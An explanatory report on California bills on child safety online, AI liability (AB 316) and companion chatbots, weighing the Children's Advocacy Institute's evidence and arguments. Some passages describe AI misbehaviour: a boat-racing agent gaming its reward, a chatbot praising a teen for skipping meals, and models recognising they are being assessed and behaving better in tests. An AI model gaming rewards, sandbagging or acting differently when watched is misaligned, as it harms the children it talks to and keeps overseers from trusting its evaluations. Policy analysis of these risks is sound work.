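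The tools for reporting cyberbullying were easier to understand, except on TikTok. Reporting it on Instagram took seven clicks, but the labels were mostly clear. Facebook had two overlapping ways to report it, and only one recorded that the victim was under 18. Snapchat never asked for the victim's age. TikTok listed fifteen reasons for a report without using the word "bullying", so a child had to guess that "Hate and harassment" was the right one.

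TikTok's last screen also invited users to submit a separate cyberbullying report and receive updates. CAI states that this invitation was not a link, but when its testers checked the process for reporting abuse images, they pressed similar text and reached a cyberbullying page. They may therefore have missed the tool that TikTok built for SB 1504, which would weaken CAI's complaint that TikTok gave users no choice of how to hear back.

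CAI sponsored both laws and wrote the test that the platforms failed. It took "reasonably accessible" to mean visible within one or two clicks of the main screen, a standard that is not in AB 1394. It also faulted all four platforms for not explaining users' rights before users submitted a report, though the law does not require this. CAI did not publish the dates of the tests, the number of testers, or any reply from the companies. App menus change often and can differ between users, so the click counts may not hold for everyone.

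The larger gap is that nobody submitted a report, so CAI could not learn whether the platforms met their deadlines or blocked the images, which matters more to a survivor than an extra click. CAI acknowledged this but still concluded that the companies had "deliberately chosen profit over protection". The screenshots show that a distressed child could easily miss the right form, but not that anyone intended this. The small print is still surprising, because these companies are so skilled at getting users to press buttons.

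### AB 1137 and the first attempt at repair

CAI had begun trying to strengthen AB 1394 before publishing the study. AB 1137, by Assemblymember Maggy Krell, would have let anyone report CSAM and allowed public prosecutors to sue. It would also have required outside audits and made them public. Howard testified for the bill at a hearing on 29 April 2025, which CalMatters transcribed in *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2025).

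Howard began with figures from INHOPE, an international network of hotlines, to show that the problem was getting worse. Children who had not reached puberty appeared in 90% of the abuse material found in 2023 and 93% in 2024. Those percentages reflect the victims' ages, not the amount of material, though INHOPE separately reported a record amount for 2024. He then told the committee that the platforms' implementation of AB 1394 was "not compassionate", and that the main change he could find at Facebook was a line of fine print. CAI had attached examples from the major platforms to its letter, so it had done at least some of its checking by April. He finished with the "see results anyway" screen.

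A mother who gave her name as Nicole made the best argument for the bill. Images of her child's abuse had circulated widely. She pointed out that many children in such images are too young to have an account, so a law that only those children can use does little for them.

Dylan Hoffman of TechNet opposed the bill but expected to move to "oppose unless amended". He said the industry wanted to discuss any existing evidence of gaps in compliance. He argued that published audits would show criminals where a platform's defences were weak, and that a brief technical fault should not carry as large a penalty as deliberate defiance. He also warned against upsetting a law that nobody had yet challenged in court. The committee passed the bill, but it later died in the Appropriations Committee.

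After the session, Howard told the Los Angeles Times that the major platforms had either not complied with the two reporting laws or had made reporting "incredibly difficult". In remarks that Gonzalez quotes, he said a new bill would "clean up the language" so as "to make sure they can't get away with it". Howard was partly conceding that the laws did not clearly prohibit what the platforms were doing. If they had, they would have needed enforcement more than clearer language.

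### The claim that 99% never got through

The new bill was AB 1946, by Wicks and Krell. Howard signed the June 2026 letter from the Children's Advocacy Institute (CAI) to two Senate committees, titled *Support and Sponsorship of AB 1946 (Wicks and Krell)* (2026), and repeated the study's main findings in it. Those findings are less relevant to AB 1709, the bill restricting social media for under-16s, because CAI had tested reporting menus and gathered no evidence on addictive features or age limits. CAI's sponsorship of AB 1946 also does not establish its position on AB 1709.

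Howard opened the letter by claiming that Vaishnavi Jayakumar, a former head of safety at Instagram, had testified that Meta deliberately buried its tool for reporting sexual exploitation, and that "99% of those who tried to report never made it through". His source was a brief that plaintiffs' lawyers filed in November 2025 in the federal litigation over social media addiction.

The passage he quotes from the brief does not support the figure. According to the brief, 1% of Instagram users who had a bad experience on the platform finished reporting it. Many of the other 99% may never have tried. If 5% had tried, for example, a fifth of them would have succeeded. Bad experiences also include far more than child abuse, and Howard himself added, in brackets, that the passage was about the process for reporting abuse images. Elsewhere in the letter he quotes Jayakumar's surprise that Instagram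 had no in-app tool for reporting child exploitation, which means Meta could not have buried one.

The 1% figure may come from a witness other than Jayakumar, because the brief cites Exhibit 168A for it but Exhibits 2A and 2B for Jayakumar's other testimony. "Intentionally complicated" is the lawyers' own description of the reporting process, not a quotation from testimony. Howard could have described the 1% completion rate accurately, and it would still be a serious criticism of Instagram.

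The letter also contains newer and more careful evidence. CAI had started to check compliance with the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a 2025 federal law that gives platforms 48 hours to remove intimate images published without consent. More than two weeks after the platforms' duties began, its auditors searched Facebook on a Windows computer and an iPhone and found no clear notice of the removal process. When they asked Facebook's AI assistant about the act, it brought up Canadian and Australian legislation. A separate Meta website had a relevant page, but Facebook's own help pages did not lead them to it.

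### AB 1946 as enacted

The 48-hour limit in AB 1946 comes from the federal law. The final text, in GovBuddy's *AB 1946* (2026), also changes most of AB 1394's other reporting rules.

| | AB 1394 | AB 1946 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may report | The minor in the image | Any California resident |
| Reporting tool | Reasonably accessible | Also clear and conspicuous, without manipulative design |
| Time to block an image | 30 days | 48 hours |
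| Time for a final decision | 30 days | 7 days |
| Limit if delay is unavoidable | 60 days | 10 days |

Text is legally "clear and conspicuous" if it is in larger type than the surrounding text, in contrasting type, or set off by marks. Instagram's small print, as CAI recorded it, would plainly fail to meet this definition. A person must also review any reported image that matches no known hash, unless the platform has already blocked the image.

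TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and the Computer & Communications Industry Association registered "concerns" instead of opposition. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1946 (Wicks)* (2026) lists these concerns. One involved the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches. If the state orders a company to scan images, a defendant might argue that the company was acting for the state and therefore needed a warrant. A court could then exclude the evidence, and a guilty person might go free.

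Legislators seem to have taken this seriously. In June the bill required platforms to run every report through hash matching, but the final text only requires them to tell the user whether they did. The industry had also objected to covering anyone who "reasonably appears to be" a minor, and the final text omits those words. Audits now go to the attorney general and, on request, to local prosecutors, but they stay confidential, as Hoffman had wanted in 2025.

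A survivor shown in an image can now seek damages even if somebody else reported it. But private suits no longer cover the requirement to provide an accessible tool, which was the sole subject of CAI's study. Only public prosecutors can enforce that requirement, with penalties of up to $250,000 a day. In 2024 Howard told Newsom that relying on the attorney general alone was "at best a recipe for no enforcement". AB 1946 reduces the risk of no enforcement by also empowering district attorneys, city attorneys and county counsels, any of whom may have more time for such a case.

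The bill met little resistance. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1946 (Wicks)* (2026) records earlier committee votes of 14 to 1 and 12 to 0. AB 1137 had died in an appropriations committee, but Wicks chaired the one that considered AB 1946. The Assembly gave final approval by 78 to 0 on 26 August, and Newsom signed the bill on 10 September 2026. It should take effect on 1 January 2027. Howard had promised to tighten both reporting laws, but AB 1946 amends only the one on abuse images. Platforms still have to decide for themselves what "prominent" means in the cyberbullying law.

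## AI liability and companion chatbots

The reporting laws governed how platforms respond to harmful posts. AB 316, an AI bill that CAI co-sponsored in 2025, removed one defense companies might raise in court but did not regulate how they build or run their products. In 2026, CAI opposed two bills that would regulate AI products because it thought their protections for children were too weak. AB 1831, a 2024 law, had already extended the state's CSAM offences to images made with AI.

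### AB 316 and the autonomy defence

Assemblymember Maggy Krell introduced AB 316 in January 2025, and CAI sponsored it with the Organization for Social Media Safety. Its main rule is that a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed someone may not use the autonomy defence, the argument that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the rule applies to any civil action and to everything from search engines and social media algorithms to the most advanced models.

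In May, TechNet warned that the bill risked creating strict liability, or liability without proof of carelessness. Chamber of Progress, another technology trade group, said it "puts the cart before the horse" by restricting what defendants may argue before anyone had decided when plaintiffs may sue. By June the objection was narrower. In a joint letter quoted in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce said they understood the bill's aim but feared that a judge might read it as excluding any evidence about an AI system, even evidence relevant to causation, foreseeability or other people's fault.

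On 2 September the Senate added a clause that protects all three kinds of evidence, according to the California Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025). Howard told Newsom that the amendments had removed the opposition. Assembly staff still reprinted TechNet's complaint from May, but the votes suggest that Howard was right. The Senate passed the bill 38 to 0 on 8 September, and the Assembly accepted the changes 78 to 0 the next day, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025). Newsom signed it on 13 October.

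Suppose a 14-year-old talks to a companion chatbot every night for four months. She says she wants to lose weight, the chatbot praises her for skipping meals, and she ends up in hospital. Her parents sue the company for negligence. AB 316 only prevents the company from arguing that it is not to blame because the chatbot generated the words autonomously. The parents must still prove that the company owed her a duty of care and breached it, perhaps by never testing long conversations with teenagers. They must also prove that the breach was a substantial factor in her illness and that she suffered losses.

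The company can still dispute causation by arguing that she was ill before she opened the app. It can dispute foreseeability by arguing that careful testing would not have revealed the behaviour. It can also blame the firm that supplied the underlying model. If a jury put her losses at $1 million and assigned 30% of the fault to that firm, the company might owe only $700,000.

The barred argument, that the AI acted on its own, relies on much the same evidence as a permitted one, that nobody could have predicted what the AI would do. Assembly staff wrote that defendants might argue that an AI acted unforeseeably, "a contention this bill seeks to foreclose". Yet the September clause expressly allows evidence about foreseeability, so judges will have to decide how far defendants can still use the autonomy defence by presenting it as an argument about foreseeability. Howard probably did not see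 the clause as a large concession. In a supplementary letter the Children's Advocacy Institute sent in July, he had already described the bill as making people pay for harm they "foreseeably cause".

### Whether the defence would have worked

The autonomy defence was weak even before AB 316. Staff of the Assembly privacy committee found no sign that anyone had used it in California and doubted it would succeed. Their Senate counterparts knew of no defendant who had won with it. Companies sued over AI had relied instead on the First Amendment, Section 230 and gaps in the plaintiff's proof, and AB 316 still allows all of these arguments.

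Plaintiffs also tend to build their cases around human decisions. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. In their lawsuit against OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, his parents call his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices". OpenAI would gain little by arguing that ChatGPT is autonomous, because the claim is about how people designed it.

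The strongest argument for AB 316 concerns AI systems that behave in ways nobody chose. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gives the example of an AI system trained to score points in a boat-racing game. It learned to drive in circles in a harbour, colliding with other boats and catching fire, because this earned more points than finishing the race. If a more capable system hurt someone through a similar strategy, a court might conclude that no human had caused the injury. AB 316 bars defendants from using that argument as a defence, though the victim could still lose if the harm was unforeseeable.

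Howard claimed that AB 316 would save the courts money. The Senate Appropriations Committee expected that removing a defence might encourage more lawsuits, at a cost of about $10,500 in staff time for each eight-hour day in court. Both predictions depend on the defence having some chance of success. The defence was weak, and if it was bound to fail, the bill would have little effect on court costs.

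### Howard's letter to the governor

On 10 September 2025, the Children's Advocacy Institute sent Howard's twelve-page request for Newsom's signature on this one-sentence rule. In it, Howard compares a company that blames its AI to the negligent owner of a dangerous dog who blames the dog. The comparison is good because he specifies a *negligent* owner. The law often makes owners of dangerous animals pay even if they were careful, but AB 316 does not impose that stricter liability on AI companies.

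Howard cites Air Canada to show that companies would try the defence. In 2022 the airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-fare ticket to his grandmother's funeral and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline refused the discount, and a tribunal in British Columbia ordered it to pay him $812.02. Howard says that Air Canada argued its AI's actions "were entirely its own". But the description of the chatbot as a separate legal entity seems to be the tribunal's summary of an argument that the airline never properly explained. The tribunal called the argument "a remarkable submission" and rejected it. A single small claim in which the defence failed is not much evidence that the problem is urgent.

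Howard's other example is weaker. Glimpse AI, which makes companion chatbots, had declined to restrict conversations about suicide, calling such limits "censorship" of its AI's "language and thoughts". The company was replying to a researcher's complaint, not making a legal argument, but Howard treats the remark as a claim that AI has free speech rights. AB 316 also would not stop a company from raising free speech in court.

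Howard is more persuasive about delay. By his count, courts took 25 years to apply ordinary product liability law to Amazon's marketplace, and the median California appeal takes about a year and a half. Even a bad argument can take that long to resolve, and a family with medical bills may accept a low settlement rather than wait. A short statute is a simple way to avoid one such appeal.

Much of the letter is about social media because, Howard argues, "no human writes" the content delivery algorithms, and AI writes and rewrites them to find whatever keeps each user watching. He is broadly right that these systems learn their rules from data, but people choose the goal and the data. A company could use his description as the kind of excuse AB 316 is meant to prevent. Howard avoids the contradiction by adding that humans "recklessly commanded" the AI to keep eyes on a screen. That command is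 the company's own conduct, so a plaintiff could sue over it without AB 316, though Section 230 would remain a much larger obstacle.

As evidence of harm, he writes that firearm suicides among children aged 10 to 14 rose by 146% between 2011 and 2020, "during the rise of social media use among the very young". His source is Everytown, a group that campaigns for gun control. That both rose in the same period doesn't show that one caused the other. Many other things changed in that decade, and the figure counts only one method of suicide, so easier access to guns could account for part of the rise. The percentage also doesn't show how many children died. An increase from 50 deaths to 123, for example, would be 146%. Better evidence would compare suicides by all methods among children who used social media heavily and similar children who did not. The figure is even less relevant to companion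 chatbots, which few children used before 2020.

The letter cites better evidence from a single case, that of Molly Russell, a British teenager who died by suicide. A coroner heard many witnesses, including one from Facebook, and found, based on what Molly had seen, that algorithms had sent her harmful material she had not requested.

Howard also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who expects that building a superhumanly smart AI under present conditions would kill "literally everyone on Earth". He quotes the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were among those who signed it. Howard also cites an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful AI systems, and describes its 33,705 signatories as AI researchers, though anyone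 could sign it.

These warnings are a poor argument for the bill, because the threat of a lawsuit makes a company careful only if victims survive to sue and the company survives to pay. Neither would be true after human extinction. Yudkowsky was calling for governments to shut down advanced AI development, a far more drastic remedy than civil liability. The warnings may still have helped Howard politically, since a rule that stops AI developers from blaming the machine sounds modest if those developers say AI could end the world.

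### SB 243, AB 1064 and the ballot measure

AB 316 concerned what companies may argue after an injury, but other bills were meant to prevent injuries. Newsom signed one of these, SB 243 by Senator Steve Padilla, on the same day as AB 316. SB 243 defines a companion chatbot as an AI system with human-like replies that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. It exempts customer service bots and some video game characters.

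Under SB 243, a company must have a procedure to prevent its chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If the company knows a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is AI and remind the user every three hours to take a break. It must also take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. An injured person can sue for actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. These duties are modest and don't limit how long a child can talk to a chatbot.

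AB 1064, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, was much stricter. Common Sense Media sponsored it and CAI backed it. The bill would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm, violence or disordered eating, or of engaging in sexually explicit conversation. The Senate had already removed several provisions and limited the bill to companion chatbots, according to the California Assembly's *Governor's Veto* (2025).

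Newsom vetoed it on 13 October, writing that it might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on children's use of chatbots. Common Sense Media, the bill's sponsor, blamed a multimillion-dollar industry campaign in *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety Legislation* (2025). Whatever the effect of the lobbying, Newsom had a point, because companies know that their models sometimes produce harmful replies despite training and could hardly claim that such a reply was unforeseeable. A judge who read "foreseeably capable" literally could have banned nearly every general-purpose chatbot for minors.

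Newsom promised to work on another bill in 2026. Early that year, Common Sense Media and OpenAI jointly proposed a ballot measure to regulate chatbots. Other child safety groups objected to its contents and to bypassing the legislature. The two organisations paused the campaign, and legislators used the measure's framework for two matching bills: AB 2023, by Buffy Wicks and Bauer-Kahan, and SB 1119, by Padilla.

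### Why CAI opposed the 2026 bills

AB 2023 and SB 1119 required far more than SB 243. By default, a child could use a chatbot for no more than one hour per conversation and two hours a day, and the company would delete each conversation within 48 hours. Only a parent could change these settings. Companies would have to assess the risks to children every year, reduce them and submit to independent audits. Prosecutors could seek up to $15,000 for each intentional violation, and a child who suffered actual harm could sue.

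CAI nevertheless registered as "oppose unless amended" on AB 2023 in April 2026. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026) lists CAI with TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and four other business groups, although CAI wanted the bill to require more and the business groups wanted it to require less. Committee staff attribute the position to CAI and do not mention Howard.

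CAI's first request was that the bill more directly address chatbots that manipulate children into seeing them as trusted friends. The bill already prohibited a chatbot from claiming to be human or conscious, discouraging breaks, or flattering a child enough to impair the child's judgment. A chatbot could obey all these rules and still tell a lonely 12-year-old every day that it had missed her. In the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026), CAI argues that a law is inadequate if it lets companies emotionally manipulate children so that they keep coming back.

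CAI's second request was for the bill to cover "substantial" psychological or emotional harm, not only "severe" harm. A boy who sleeps badly and avoids his friends for a term because of a chatbot has suffered substantial harm, but a court might not call it severe. The business groups also objected to the bill's wording, saying that children differ so much in age and resilience that a company could not tell what would severely harm a "reasonable child". CAI's wording would have covered more children, but it would not have made the test clearer.

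Children Now, another advocacy group, also objected to "severe" and wanted the bill to address chatbots that seem friendly or romantic, but it registered as a supporter seeking changes. CAI could have done the same but chose formal opposition, perhaps hoping for more bargaining power. That choice also gave legislators a reason to think that child safety groups were divided.

CAI's third request was for risk assessments to cover the risk of "AI knowing it is being assessed and then cheating". Researchers call a model's knowledge that it is being assessed "evaluation awareness". A company might run a thousand test conversations in which an adult pretends to be an unhappy 13-year-old. If the model recognises the tests and behaves better in them, the results reveal little about how it treats real children. In December 2026, months after the bills were settled, the UK AI Security Institute reported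 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that a recent model often considered the possibility that it was being tested. CAI had identified a real problem, though a model that suspects a test does not necessarily cheat on it.

The bill partly addressed that problem by requiring risk assessments to consider data from actual use. A company that reads records of real conversations does not depend on tests alone, but it would find the bad behaviour only after children had encountered it. The default deletion of conversations after 48 hours would also leave the company fewer records to read.

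### The free speech question

These bills regulate what a chatbot may say, so they raise First Amendment questions more directly than AB 316 does. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection argued that a state can restrict an AI "operating on its own", borrowing the phrase from the law professor Cass Sunstein. Staff also cited Justice Amy Coney Barrett's suggestion in her *Moody* opinion that an algorithm's choices may receive less protection the further they are from any human decision. Howard's description of feeds that no human writes could help him on the First Amendment, though it complicates his position on liability.

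Sunstein warns that restrictions on AI speech might violate the rights of human beings. The law professor Eugene Volokh and his co-authors add that when people carefully shape a model's answers to reflect their own views, the answers may express those people's ideas. Courts would then have to judge how much human involvement is enough. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida rejected a First Amendment defence by the chatbot company Character.AI and let a suit over the suicide of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III proceed. The parties settled, so no appeals court ruled on the question.

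### What became of the bills

The April amendments mostly addressed the business groups' objections. They limited the privacy and discrimination provisions to violations of existing law and prevented the attorney general from sharing audit reports with private advocacy groups, which could have included CAI. But two changes strengthened the bills by requiring companies to reduce every foreseeable risk to children, even one their own assessment had missed, and to warn a parent with a linked account within 12 hours instead of 24 if a child was in danger.

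By June, CAI was no longer listed as an opponent of AB 2023. The Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026), from 15 June, and the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026), from 23 June, list it as neither an opponent nor a supporter. This is poor evidence that CAI had changed its mind, because other groups are also missing from the lists. TechNet is absent from the first but appears among the opponents in the second, and Common Sense Media, a supporter in April, is in neither. CAI also had little reason to be satisfied, since the bill still covered only "severe" psychological harm.

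Because the two bills were nearly identical, the legislature needed only one. CalMatters' *AB 2023* (2026) shows that AB 2023 went to the inactive file on 30 August at Padilla's request. LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026) records that SB 1119 had passed the Senate 39 to 0 in May. The Assembly passed it 64 to 4 on 31 August, and Newsom signed it on 10 September as Adam's Law, after Adam Raine. The final version also holds companies liable if they fail to prevent romantic role-play and emotional manipulation, so CAI seems to have obtained at least part of its first request, though other groups had asked for similar protection.

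OpenAI supported the law, which it said "pairs strong protections with continued access to useful AI tools" (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). If a family sues OpenAI or another chatbot company under Adam's Law, AB 316 will also apply, and the company will not be able to argue that its chatbot acted alone.
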